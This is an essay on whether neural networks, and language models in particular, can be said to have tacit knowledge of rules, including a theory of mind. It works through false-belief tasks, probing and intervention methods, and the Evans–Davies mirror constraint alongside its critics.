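# Tacit representation in neural networks and the attribution of implicit beliefs

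## Tacit knowledge, theory of mind and what a probe does

Many philosophers of language and mind use the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge of a rule that the knower does not store as a statement but that corresponds to a real cause of the knower's behaviour. For example, speakers of English follow rules of grammar that few of them could state. The idea may also apply to large language models, which are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Some of these models behave as if they knew how beliefs work. In people, psychologists call that capacity theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to use them to predict and explain behaviour. Whether language models have anything of the kind depends partly on their internal workings, which researchers have begun to study.

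The test materials in *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) include a story about Tom, who leaves his keys in a bowl near the front door and goes running. While he is away, Mia moves the keys to a desk drawer. The reader has to say whether Tom will look first in the bowl or the drawer when he returns. The right answer is the bowl, because Tom did not see the keys move. A language model answers correctly if it gives "bowl" a higher probability than "drawer" as the next word. It might do so because it represents Tom's false belief about his keys, or only because it has learned that the first container is usually the answer in stories with two containers.

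Stories like Tom's are false-belief tasks, in which a character's belief differs from the facts and the subject must say what the character thinks or will do. Wimmer and Perner introduced the task in 1983 to study the age at which children come to understand other people's beliefs, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. The belief must differ from the facts because, if Tom had watched Mia, a child could ignore Tom and still answer correctly by remembering where the keys were.

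Language models have a mixed record on the task. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 openly downloadable models on 192 short passages of this type. The character was present when the object moved in half of the passages and away in the other half. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the object's starting and final places. In 14 of the 41 models, these probabilities shifted reliably with what the character could know. The best model favoured the right place 74.5% of the time and the average model 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and about 82.7% for people. These models are small by current standards. Frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), though simple changes to a test can still lower their scores.

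### Three grades of knowing a rule

A correct answer about Tom agrees with the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) follows the philosopher Martin Davies in distinguishing three grades of knowing a rule. Agreeing with the rule is the weakest grade.

The most demanding grade is explicit representation, in which the system stores the rule or fact as an item that it retrieves and consults. Cyc, a symbolic AI system whose programmers gave it a large set of written rules and facts, represents knowledge this way. So does a question-answering program with the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" in its database. When a user asks for the capital of France, the program finds the sentence and answers "Paris" because of it.

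Conformity requires much less, only that behaviour match the rule, whatever produces it. Budding's example is a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly. Its behaviour conforms to the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, but it may conform equally well to the rule that slitted pupils mean cat and round pupils mean dog. If every cat in the pictures has both pointy ears and slitted pupils, and every dog has neither, correct answers cannot favour one rule over the other. A picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would distinguish the two rules. However, the rule that fitted would still only describe what the network does, without showing which part of the network is responsible or what would happen if someone altered that part.

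Such mistakes happen in practice. Budding gives the example of a vision model that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined in 2019. The model labelled pictures of horses correctly because the horse pictures in its training data all carried a watermark.

Tom's story has the same problem. The bowl is where Tom last saw his keys, but it is also the first container in the story and the place where he put them, so at least three rules give the answer "bowl". Trott and colleagues guarded against the crudest of these by varying which place a passage mentioned first and which it mentioned last. Their passages in which the character stays and watches the move also count against the rule "answer with the place where he put it". But a model could pass both checks with a rule that doesn't involve belief, by answering with the old place if the character was away during the move and with the new place otherwise.

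Further changes to the story can expose some rules of this kind. The psychologist Tomer Ullman took a task in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and made the bag transparent. The person can now see the popcorn, so there is no false belief to attribute. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes how GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, passed the original task and failed the altered one in many of his examples. Passing both is evidence that a newer model conforms to a better rule, but explaining why it passes requires another kind of evidence.

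Tacit knowledge of a rule lies between merely conforming to the rule and representing it explicitly. The system contains no statement of the rule that it could look up, but something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour the rule describes. Attributing tacit knowledge is therefore a claim about causes, and it can be false even when the system's behaviour fits the rule perfectly. W. V. Quine raised a difficulty in 1970 for the linguist Noam Chomsky's use of the idea. Many different sets of rules fit the same behaviour, so if a speaker represents none of them explicitly, it is unclear what makes it true that one set guides the speaker while the others merely fit. According to Budding, Davies answers by constraining how the system's inner causes must be arranged, which lets experiments address Quine's question.

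Some philosophers object to calling this knowledge. A speaker can have tacit knowledge of a rule of syntax without having the concepts needed to state it, and uses it for little besides forming sentences, whereas an ordinary belief can serve many purposes. Budding keeps the word "knowledge" and asks only about its causal role. That seems fair, since the dispute about Tom's story is about what causes the answer.

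The use of "tacit" for rules that cause behaviour from within goes back to the 1960s debate over Chomsky's claim, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, that every speaker knows the grammar of her language. Two other uses of the word do not concern such rules. Michael Polanyi, whom *Tacit knowledge second stab* (2020) presents as the main promoter of the idea of tacit knowledge in twentieth-century philosophy, meant that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) use the word for what scientists absorb by talking to one another in closed groups of experts.

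### Three questions about one answer

People who ask whether a language model "understands belief" may be asking any of three questions, and answering one often does little to settle the others.

They may want to know whether the model has beliefs of its own. Philosophers disagree widely about this, as Millière and Buckner's survey in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) shows. Sceptics regard attributing beliefs to a model as a category error. Cappelen and Dever argue that people reliably recognise models as answering questions, and that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions. Goldstein and Levinstein think models have robust inner states that represent the world, but doubt that these states amount to beliefs. One reason for doubt is that a model's output can change with the wording of the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with a stable belief.

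Whether the model represents what a *character* believes is a separate question from whether it has beliefs of its own. In Tom's story, a model with its own beliefs would presumably believe the keys are in the drawer, but it should attribute to Tom the belief that they are in the bowl. One can hold that language models keep track of Tom's beliefs but have none themselves. Similarly, a shop's database can record which customers have heard about a delay, and nobody thinks the database believes anything about the delay.

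Whether the model knows a theory of how beliefs work is a further question. Such a theory would include the principles that people form beliefs from what they see, keep them until something changes their minds, and act on them even when they are false. A model could track where Tom thinks his keys are without knowing any of this. The test materials with Tom's story also include one about a bus timetable. The agency printed it last month and has since moved one departure an hour later, and the reader has to say what the old copy shows. The timetable is out of date in much the same way as Tom's belief, but it has no mind. A general routine for handling records that miss an update would get both stories right.

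The phrase "theory of mind" makes this last question easy to overlook, because it names an ability that need not rest on a theory. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, separate three claims that researchers make when they say a model "has" theory of mind. The weakest is that the model's answers match people's. A stronger claim is that the model also reaches its answers by the computation that people use. The strongest adds that this computation is theory-like, meaning that it contains an account of how mental states produce actions and inverts that account to infer mental states from actions.

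Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to show that two systems can give the same answers in different ways. In the test, an experimenter marks a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows the subject its reflection. If the subject reaches for its own forehead, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, and its success would be no reason to think that children pass in the same way.

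Their strongest claim ties knowing a theory to computing as people do, but a model could do either without the other. Perhaps people predict what Tom will do by simulation, running their own decision process on his situation without any theory of how minds work. If so, a model that computed as people do would have no theory of belief.

### Activations, probes and interventions

A neural network consists of layers of simple units with weighted connections between them. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the connection weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result on. Training gradually adjusts the weights over a huge number of examples. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the task is to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

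Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and revise that vector layer by layer. In each layer, an attention mechanism brings in information from other tokens in the text, giving more weight to those that matter in context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", this lets the vector for "it" take up information from "class". Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, and different heads can specialise in different relations between words. A feed-forward network then processes each vector further. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

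A network's activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer and position. They change with every text the model reads, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. At the end of Tom's story, the model uses the activations at the last position to choose between "bowl" and "drawer". The sentence "Tom thinks the keys are in the bowl" is not written anywhere in them. There are thousands of numbers, and each may take part in many different computations. This is why Budding denies that such networks have explicit knowledge of rules.

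Researchers test whether a model's activations carry a particular piece of information by training a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict it from them. To build a probe for belief, a researcher writes many stories and labels each by whether the character's belief is true or false. She runs the model on all of them and records the activations, say those of one attention head at the last token. She then fits the probe on some of the stories, leaving the model's own weights unchanged, and tests it on the rest.

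The most common choice is a linear probe, and *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) uses the standard version, logistic regression. If *h* is the vector of activations, the probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The probe multiplies each activation in the vector *h* by a weight from the vector *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, which is treated as the probability that the character's belief is true. Fitting the probe means choosing the *w* and *b* that make these probabilities best match the labels. The fitted *w* gives a direction in the space of activations. Moving along this direction changes the probe's classification from "false belief" to "true belief" at the boundary where *w* · *h* + *b* equals zero.

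If a probe does well on new stories, the property is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it. The words of Tom's story already determine what he believes, so the relevant information is in the model's input. A linear probe's success shows that some of this information is in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to pick up. The probe may also have learned something else. If every false-belief story in the set contains a phrase like "while he was out", a probe could score perfectly by detecting the phrase. Even a probe that avoids this problem shows only a correlation, as Millière and Buckner stress. The information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it.

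To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers intervene, which means they deliberately change the activations or the weights to see which outputs change. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. A probe can often detect from a model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. When Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased that information, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects, which is good evidence that it had relied on the information.

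Interventions can also reveal how the causes of a network's answers are arranged, which matters more for tacit knowledge. Budding imagines a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". It might have memorised each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately, or it might process them all through one shared mechanism. Both versions could give the same answers, but changing one pathway in the memorising network would change only one answer, while changing the shared mechanism would change every answer about the Eiffel Tower. Budding warns that in real networks an intervention may affect more predictions than the experimenter intended, so a change in the target answer is weak evidence until the experimenter has checked the answers that should have stayed the same.

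### From a decodable belief to a theory

The argument that a model tacitly knows a theory of mind depends on four claims, which need different evidence. The first is that what Tom believes can be decoded from the model's activations, which a probe that works on new stories can show. The second is that the model represents Tom's belief. This requires that the activations be about his belief, not merely correlate with some feature of the wording, and that they can be wrong. On the accounts that Millière and Buckner survey, a state that could never misrepresent Tom's belief would not represent it.

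The next claim is that the model uses the representation. If a researcher shifts the activations so that the probe's output changes from "bowl" to "drawer", the model should now predict that Tom goes to the drawer, but its answer about where the keys really are should not change. Many philosophers would treat this claim as part of the previous one, because they think a state must be used to represent anything. Use is still worth asking about separately, because an intervention can show that a state affects the output without showing what the state represents.

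The last claim is that these states and their effects are organised as a theory. This requires a single inner mechanism behind all the cases that fall under one principle about belief, such as the principle that people who miss a change go on believing what they believed before. A model could fail to meet this requirement even if it represented Tom's belief and used that representation to predict where he looks. It might use three unrelated mechanisms, one each for moved objects, mislabelled bags and out-of-date gossip. Its answers might be just as good as those of a model with one mechanism for all three, but it would not have tacit knowledge of the principle.

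## The structural criterion of Evans and Davies

The demand for a single mechanism behind all the cases that fall under a principle grew out of an argument about grammar. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagined two complete sets of rules for English that allow exactly the same sentences. One is old-fashioned and draws on Latin grammar, and the other is a streamlined set by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. The boys at one Danish school learn English from the old-fashioned rules, the boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike. In Quine's terms, both sets of rules fit the speech of all the boys, because both describe it correctly. But each set guides only the boys who learned it, because it causes only their speech.

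Both sets also fit the speech of native English speakers. Quine held that neither set guides these speakers, since he thought a rule could guide only someone who knows it and can state it. But Chomsky and his followers thought that native speakers have one particular set of rules implicitly in mind, and that linguists should find out which. Quine did not rule this out, but he asked what evidence could favour one set over its equivalents.

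Suppose one grammar divides the sentence "ABC" into "AB" and "C", while an equivalent grammar divides it into "A" and "BC". A linguist could ask native speakers which division is real, but she doesn't understand her own question because she doesn't know what would make either division real. Quine thought the evidence had to come from speakers' dispositions to behave in observable ways. These had to go beyond accepting and rejecting sentences, because both grammars allow the same sentences.

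Quine accepted that nobody learns the sentences of English one by one. A speaker can produce infinitely many sentences, so she must have some habit of building them from parts, and he considered this too obvious to argue about. A full answer to him therefore needs a way to choose between rival sets of rules that *all* build sentences from parts.

### A language of a hundred sentences

Gareth Evans answered Quine's question in "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), using rules of meaning instead of rules of grammar. His example is a language with ten names ("a", "b", "c" and so on) and ten predicates ("F", "G", "H" and so on). Each sentence consists of one predicate and one name, so the language has a hundred sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means bald, "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. Wright examines the example in detail in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical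 Project?* (1986).

A theory of meaning for this language is a set of axioms from which one can derive the condition under which each sentence is true. The simplest such theory is a list of a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. Another theory needs only 21:

- ten axioms for the names, such as "'a' denotes John";
- ten axioms for the predicates, such as "an object satisfies 'F' if and only if it is bald";
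- one axiom for combining them: a sentence is true if and only if the object that its name denotes satisfies its predicate.

By the combination axiom, "Fa" is true if and only if the object that "a" denotes satisfies "F". The axiom for "a" identifies this object as John, and the axiom for "F" replaces "satisfies 'F'" with "is bald", so "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. The list theory reaches the same result in one step. Someone who understands all hundred sentences conforms to both theories, so her answers cannot show which of them she tacitly knows.

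Evans proposed that tacit knowledge of an axiom is a disposition. A speaker *U* tacitly knows that "a" denotes John if and only if she has a disposition of this form:

For every predicate Φ and condition Ψ, if *U* tacitly knows that an object satisfies Φ if and only if it is Ψ, and *U* hears the sentence Φa, then *U* judges that the sentence is true if and only if John is Ψ.

The disposition for "F" has the same form, with the roles of names and predicates swapped. If the speaker tacitly knows which object a name denotes and hears a sentence that combines "F" with that name, she judges that the sentence is true if and only if that object is bald.

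So far this gives no reason to prefer the 21-axiom theory, because the list theory gets all the same judgements right. Evans therefore understood dispositions in what he called a "full-blooded" sense. Having a disposition in this sense means having an underlying state that causes the behaviour. Tacit knowledge of the list theory requires a hundred such states. Tacit knowledge of the 21-axiom theory requires one state for each word, or twenty in all. Two of these states cause the speaker's reaction to any given sentence, and each state helps cause her reactions to ten sentences.

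Wright objects that these definitions are circular, because Evans explains tacit knowledge of names in terms of tacit knowledge of predicates, and vice versa. Wright grants that understanding a name involves being able to combine it with predicates one understands, but he expects more from the definition of a disposition. One can avoid the circularity by defining all twenty states at once, as any ten states for names and ten for predicates such that each pair of a name state and a predicate state produces the right judgement about the corresponding sentence. That definition doesn't assume that the reader already knows what tacit knowledge of a predicate is.

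### Learning and loss

If the two theories require different inner states, they should predict different patterns of learning. Suppose a learner has heard "Fa" and "Gb" and has worked out what each word contributes. If she has a state for each word, she can understand "Fb" and "Ga" without further teaching. Ten sentences, each with a new name and a new predicate, would introduce all twenty words, and she could then understand the other ninety sentences. A learner with a separate state for each sentence would have to learn all hundred individually.

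Damage would have different effects too. A speaker who loses her state for "a" stops understanding all ten sentences about John. If she also loses her state for "F", she stops understanding nineteen in total. A speaker with a separate state for each sentence could lose the state for "Fa" and still understand the other ninety-nine.

This evidence is the kind Quine asked for, because it concerns observable behaviour and goes beyond what speakers say about sentences they already understand. Evans thought that a complete neurophysiological account of the speaker would settle the matter. Wright objects that scientists would use the evidence from learning and loss to decide which neurophysiological account to accept. The disagreement matters less for an artificial network, because experimenters can intervene on its components directly.

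However, evidence from loss can mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts a counterexample by Martin Davies, whose work builds on Evans's. Davies imagines a speaker who has memorised the list theory and keeps its hundred axioms in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. Two nutrients keep the cells alive, one supplied by row and the other by column. If the supply to the row for "a" fails, she forgets all ten sentences about John, exactly as if she had lost a single state for "a", even though she memorised each sentence separately. According to Davies, the arrangement that produces this pattern of loss is not sensitive to the information in the cells.

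His remedy is to look at revision as well. Suppose the speaker learns that "Fa" is now about Bill instead of John. If she has a single state for "a", revising it changes how she understands all ten sentences that contain "a". The speaker with the grid would change only one cell and still take "Ga" to be about John.

### The five per cent difference

Wright noticed that the theory has 21 axioms but Evans asks for only 20 states, because the axiom for combining names with predicates has no state of its own. It doesn't need one, since a speaker with Evans's 20 dispositions already combines names and predicates correctly. But the theory would be useless without this axiom, so Evans's dispositions cannot be a satisfactory account of the content of its axioms.

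A theory with 20 axioms fits Evans's states better. It keeps the ten axioms for names and puts the rule for combining names with predicates into each predicate's axiom. For example, the axiom for "F" becomes "a sentence made of 'F' and a name is true if and only if the object the name denotes is bald". Deriving the meaning of "Fa" then takes two axioms instead of three. The difference between 20 and 21 axioms is the five per cent in the title of Davies's 1987 paper, "Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory: Can a 5% Difference Matter?"

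Quine worried about this kind of choice. Both theories build the meanings of sentences from the meanings of words, and they yield the same hundred results. If nothing in a speaker could favour one theory over the other, Quine's challenge would stand, even though Evans had found a good reason to reject the list.

Davies answers that the difference can matter, because the causal structure of the speaker's abilities should mirror the structure of the theory's derivations. Where the derivations for several sentences use the same axiom, a single causal factor should contribute to the speaker's understanding of all of them. This requirement is often called the mirror constraint. The 21-axiom theory uses its combination axiom for every sentence, so a speaker who tacitly knows that theory must have a state that helps her understand all hundred sentences, whereas the 20-axiom theory requires no such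 state.

Patterns of loss are poor evidence for a state of this kind. A speaker who lost it would stop understanding the whole language, but so would one who went deaf. The way a speaker revises her understanding when meanings change is better evidence. For example, joining a name to a predicate could come to mean that the named object does *not* satisfy the predicate, so that "Fa" would mean that John is not bald. The following table shows how many separate changes a speaker would then need to make under each theory.

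| Theory | Axioms | Axioms per sentence | Changes if "a" gets a new bearer | Changes if combination gets a new meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List theory | 100 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Twenty-axiom theory | 20 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 21-axiom theory | 21 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Revision can also mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why there should not be a nutrient story for revision too. Such a story could add to the memory grid a device that responds to any change in one cell by rewriting the other nine in its row. The speaker would then revise her understanding as if she had one state for "a", although she still looks up each sentence separately. This objection can be answered if revision is treated as evidence for the structure and not as its definition. The structure Davies requires is a mechanism that helps produce the speaker's judgement whenever she hears a sentence with "a". The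 rewriting device does nothing at that moment. The nutrients are active then, but they only keep the cells alive and do not affect which judgement she makes.

### Davies's three constraints

By 1990 Davies had turned the idea into a general three-part test for whether a system tacitly knows a rule. Budding explains the test and applies it to language models.

**Semantic description.** The system's inputs and outputs must represent something. Without this condition, a stomach might pass the test, because one enzyme can help digest many foods and is therefore a common cause of many similar transitions. But nobody thinks the stomach knows a rule. Describing what the inputs and outputs represent also reveals the patterns that matter for the rest of the test, such as the fact that all ten sentences with "a" in Evans's language are about John.

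**Causal systematicity** requires a causal common factor for each pattern, which is one inner mechanism that mediates all the transitions from input to output that show the pattern. Davies defines systematicity relative to a pattern, so a system can have it for some patterns and lack it for others. A speaker might have ten states, one for each name, each containing a list of the ten sentences with that name. Her understanding would be systematic relative to the names but not the predicates, because her understanding of the ten sentences with the predicate "F" would have ten separate causes.

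**Syntactic structure.** The inputs that belong to a pattern must share a property that makes the system process them through the same mechanism. "Syntactic" here refers to the physical properties of inputs that determine what they cause, not to grammar. In Evans's language, the shared property is the sound of the name "a". If John had a different name in every sentence about him, the sentences would share a subject but no sound that could engage a single mechanism. The syntactic constraint connects the other two by explaining how inputs with similar meanings could have similar effects. Davies argued that neural networks generally fail to meet it.

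As Budding reads Davies, a causal common factor may have a meaning that an observer could describe, but the test doesn't require the factor to represent anything. This is part of what separates tacit knowledge from explicit representation.

The syntactic constraint looks harder to satisfy for a principle about belief than for a name. Every sentence about John in Evans's language contains "a", but a story about moved keys and a story about out-of-date gossip may have no important word in common, though both involve someone who missed a change. For one mechanism to handle both stories, something must first give them a common property that the mechanism can respond to.

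### Whether it is knowledge

Evans denied that tacit knowledge of an axiom is a belief. Wright recounts Evans's example of a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. A person who believes a food is poisonous might avoid it, keep it from her family or eat a little every day to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and wants. The rat can only avoid the food, so saying that it believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to the statement that the food once made the rat sick and the rat now avoids it.

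Tacit knowledge that "a" denotes John is similarly limited, since it only helps the speaker understand sentences containing "a". Wright thinks the case for calling it a belief is even weaker than in the rat's case. One can at least imagine behaviour that would show a real belief in the rat, such as slipping some of the food into an experimenter's tea, but it is hard to say what a speaker might do with her axiom if her desires were different. The philosopher John Campbell objected that some ordinary knowledge also serves few projects, such as knowledge of the plot structure of *Bleak House*. Wright answers that such knowledge still affects behaviour in different ways as the person's other beliefs and desires change. For example, someone who knows the plot can explain it, lie about it or keep quiet.

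Evans described tacit knowledge as "inferentially insulated" from the person's other thoughts. She cannot combine it with her beliefs to produce new ones, and she can have it without concepts such as denotation. Philosophers call such states subdoxastic, meaning that they help to cause beliefs without being beliefs. Stephen Stich, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), defends the distinction and identifies two features that beliefs have and subdoxastic states lack. People have conscious access to their beliefs, and their beliefs are inferentially integrated, which means that people can combine them to draw further conclusions.

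A state could have one of the two features without the other. A Brains Blog post, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gives the example of someone who has conscious access to a principle of syntax and is ready to judge it true. She also believes that Chomsky is mistaken if the principle is true, but she is not disposed to infer that he is mistaken. One could say that she believes the principle and is being irrational, or that the principle is too isolated to count as one of her beliefs. Either way, the case doesn't support treating ordinary tacit knowledge as belief, because the speaker of Evans's language has neither conscious access to its axioms nor any ability to reason with them.

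*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that tacit knowledge is not knowledge of any kind, because Evans and Davies have narrowed down which theory matches the speaker's causal structure but have done nothing to connect this structure with reasons, justification or concepts. It is hard to see how more evidence about causes could supply that connection. But the objection does not challenge their claim about the speaker's causal structure.

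The objection does affect how much we can infer. A person who grasps that people act on false beliefs can use this to predict what someone will do, deceive them, or break bad news gently. A mechanism that only helped a language model say where characters will look for things might meet Davies's three constraints and still be as isolated as an axiom in a theory of meaning.

### One theory or a family of theories

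The mirror constraint excludes many theories that fit a speaker's behaviour, but it probably leaves more than one. The twenty-axiom theory states how names and predicates combine in its axioms for predicates, but a second theory can state this in its axioms for names instead. The second theory's axiom for "a" is "a sentence made of 'a' and a predicate is true if and only if John satisfies the predicate", and its axiom for "F" is that an object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald. It also has twenty axioms, one for each word, and uses two of them for every sentence. A speaker with twenty states mirrors both theories equally well. On either theory, she would change one state if she learned a new meaning for "a" or "F", and ten if the meaning of combining a name with a predicate changed.

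So the constraint seems to select a family of theories that group sentences by cause in the same way. This partly answers Quine, because it gives a reason to say that some sets of rules guide a speaker while others merely fit the speaker's behavior, but it doesn't always identify a single set. Interpretability researchers have met a similar problem when they try to identify the algorithm inside a trained network. For some purposes a family is enough. If every theory in it has a single principle about people who miss a change, the wording of that principle may not matter much.

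Wright raises a more serious doubt about whether the evidence supports any theory of *meaning*. Even if speakers do gain and lose all the sentences about John together, one could keep the list theory and add that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence with "a". This describes the same causal structure without claiming that "a" denotes anything. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports the philosopher Alexander Miller's reply that a theory is about meaning if its success depends on whether it gives the right meanings, whatever the content of its axioms.

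Miller's reply explains why the 21-axiom theory counts as a theory of meaning, but Wright's expanded list still has to be ruled out. The best reason to reject it may be that it predicts less. Suppose the speaker learns a new predicate, "P", which means tall. If she tacitly knows that "a" denotes John, she should take "Pa" to be true if and only if John is tall. The expanded list implies only that a certain state will be involved, not what it will contribute. Similarly, finding a component that is active whenever a network handles a story about belief is a weaker result than knowing what that component will do in a new kind of story.

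Wright also objects that, if Evans is right, theorists need data on how speakers learn to understand sentences and how they lose that ability before they can guess which categories of word the speakers' states correspond to. In practice, philosophers assumed roughly the categories that the logician Gottlob Frege had invented. Anyone who looks for a theory of mind in a network takes a similar risk, because the theory's principles usually come from philosophers and psychologists, and the network's abilities may be divided up differently.

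### Wright's and Peacocke's alternatives

Wright himself proposes treating a theory of meaning as a programme. He compares speakers to pigeons, which can find their way home from places they have never seen. A theorist could explain this by writing a programme that takes a description of what the bird can sense and produces an instruction about what to fly towards. Nobody would suppose the pigeon believes the programme. The theorist can write it without studying any birds, and scientists can then find out whether and how real pigeons embody it. Theorists of meaning could likewise work out a programme for understanding sentences and leave scientists to discover whether speakers embody it.

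Wright's proposal explains why philosophers could make progress without data on learning and loss. It also relaxes the mirror constraint, since Wright sees no reason to expect each axiom to correspond to exactly one brain state. But a looser correspondence makes it harder to say which of several programmes a speaker embodies when all of them give the same results, which was Quine's question. Wright offers the proposal only as a possible outline of a better account, and admits that what it is for a system to "embody" information still needs explaining. The mirror constraint is one attempt to explain it.

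Christopher Peacocke's "Explanation in Computational Psychology" (1986) proposed a condition that concerns information instead of causal structure. The vision scientist David Marr had distinguished what a system computes (level 1) from the algorithm it uses (level 2). Peacocke added a "level 1.5" between them, which specifies the information that the algorithm draws on. An algorithm that processes the name before the predicate and one that processes the predicate first could both draw on the information that "a" denotes John. A speaker who had memorised the list would not draw on this information, because she would go straight from each sentence to its meaning.

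Peacocke's and Davies's accounts agree about most speakers, but they seem to disagree about speakers who store the same information more than once. A speaker might have ten separate copies of the information that "a" denotes John, and consult each copy for only one of the ten sentences about him. All ten judgements draw on the same information, so she appears to meet Peacocke's condition. She does not meet Davies's criterion, because no single mechanism mediates the ten judgements. Altering one copy would change her understanding of only one sentence.

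## Whether distributed networks can meet the criterion

Davies set out his three constraints to ask whether neural networks could tacitly know rules, and in 1990 he concluded that networks with distributed representation could not. In such a network, a pattern of activation across many units represents coffee or Paris, and each unit is part of many patterns. Language models work this way too. If Davies was right, no language model tacitly knows a principle about belief, however well it does on stories like Tom's.

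### The pattern for "coffee"

Davies relied on an observation by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky (1988). A symbolic program uses the same symbol for "coffee" wherever the word occurs. In a distributed network, the pattern for "coffee" differs slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", because the surrounding words influence it. As Budding presents it, Davies's argument runs roughly as follows:

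1. A network tacitly knows a rule only if one mechanism mediates all the transitions that fall under the rule.
2. One mechanism can do this only if the inputs share a property that engages it.
3. In a distributed network, the pattern for "coffee" changes with its context.
4. So inputs about coffee share no property that could engage one mechanism.
5. So different inputs about coffee may engage different mechanisms, and the network has no tacit knowledge of a rule about coffee.

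Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Two patterns can differ overall and still have something in common, just as a person's signatures vary but share features that a bank clerk can recognise. Davies also needs to show that nothing relevant stays constant when the pattern shifts, and Smolensky's example doesn't show this.

The conclusion is also surprising because it puts distributed networks in the same class as a list of memorised sentences, which has no common mechanisms either. Such a list is no help with new sentences, but networks often handle them well. Millière and Buckner describe tests on artificial datasets in which a transformer has to use familiar words in new combinations. Standard transformers are almost perfect at this when the grammatical structure is familiar. Evans would expect the same of a learner with a separate state for each word, who could understand ninety new sentences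 after hearing ten.

Transformers did much worse when the structure was new, for example when prepositional phrases were nested more deeply than in training. Later work traced some of these failures to quirks of the tests. The results suggest that transformers reuse something when they process a familiar word, but they don't show that what they reuse is a single mechanism.

### Networks without separate beliefs

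In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) used distributed representation to argue for a more radical conclusion, that people have no beliefs if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the most widely debated argument from neural networks to eliminativism, the view that beliefs and desires do not exist.

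The argument starts from a common-sense assumption that Ramsey and colleagues call propositional modularity: beliefs are separate states with meanings, and each can be active on one occasion and idle on another. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief could have led him to this conclusion. Common sense assumes that there is a fact about whether he used one or both, which requires that each belief can be active without the other.

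Ramsey and colleagues then built a small network that seems to violate the criterion. Network A had 16 input units, eight coding the animal and eight coding the property, along with four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it to judge 16 sentences such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. Many of its weights contributed to each answer, and each weight helped to encode many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one particular sentence helped to cause an answer.

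Ramsey and colleagues trained Network B in the same way as Network A but added the sentence "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new sentence. Both networks encode the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues could find no other shared feature that a theory of networks could describe. Such a theory would therefore not treat the people who believe that dogs have fur as a psychological kind, although common sense does.

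The comparison of the two networks is weaker evidence than it looks. Separately trained networks often differ throughout even if they learn the same facts, because training can start from different random weights. A more informative test would be to change one trained network's answer to a single sentence and see whether its other answers stay the same.

Ramsey and colleagues discuss several replies, including a doubt from Daniel Dennett and others that networks like these could scale up to the number of things a person remembers. Ramsey and colleagues answered that their claim was only conditional, and would be true even if the networks turned out to be bad models of memory. Large language models have since made Dennett's doubt much weaker.

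Other critics looked for beliefs in the activations. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take on particular values, and one could identify the belief with that pattern. Ramsey and colleagues objected that beliefs last, whereas a pattern disappears when the next input arrives. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, usually without thinking about it. The critics could say instead that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. But the same weights underlie all the network's dispositions, so it is hard to see how one of them could be active while another was not.

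William Lycan took a looser view of what counts as a belief. He expected the word "belief" to refer to some inner state that carries information, even if that state turned out to have few of the properties people ordinarily attribute to beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues thought this too permissive, because it would also let someone say that phlogiston exists and is really oxygen.

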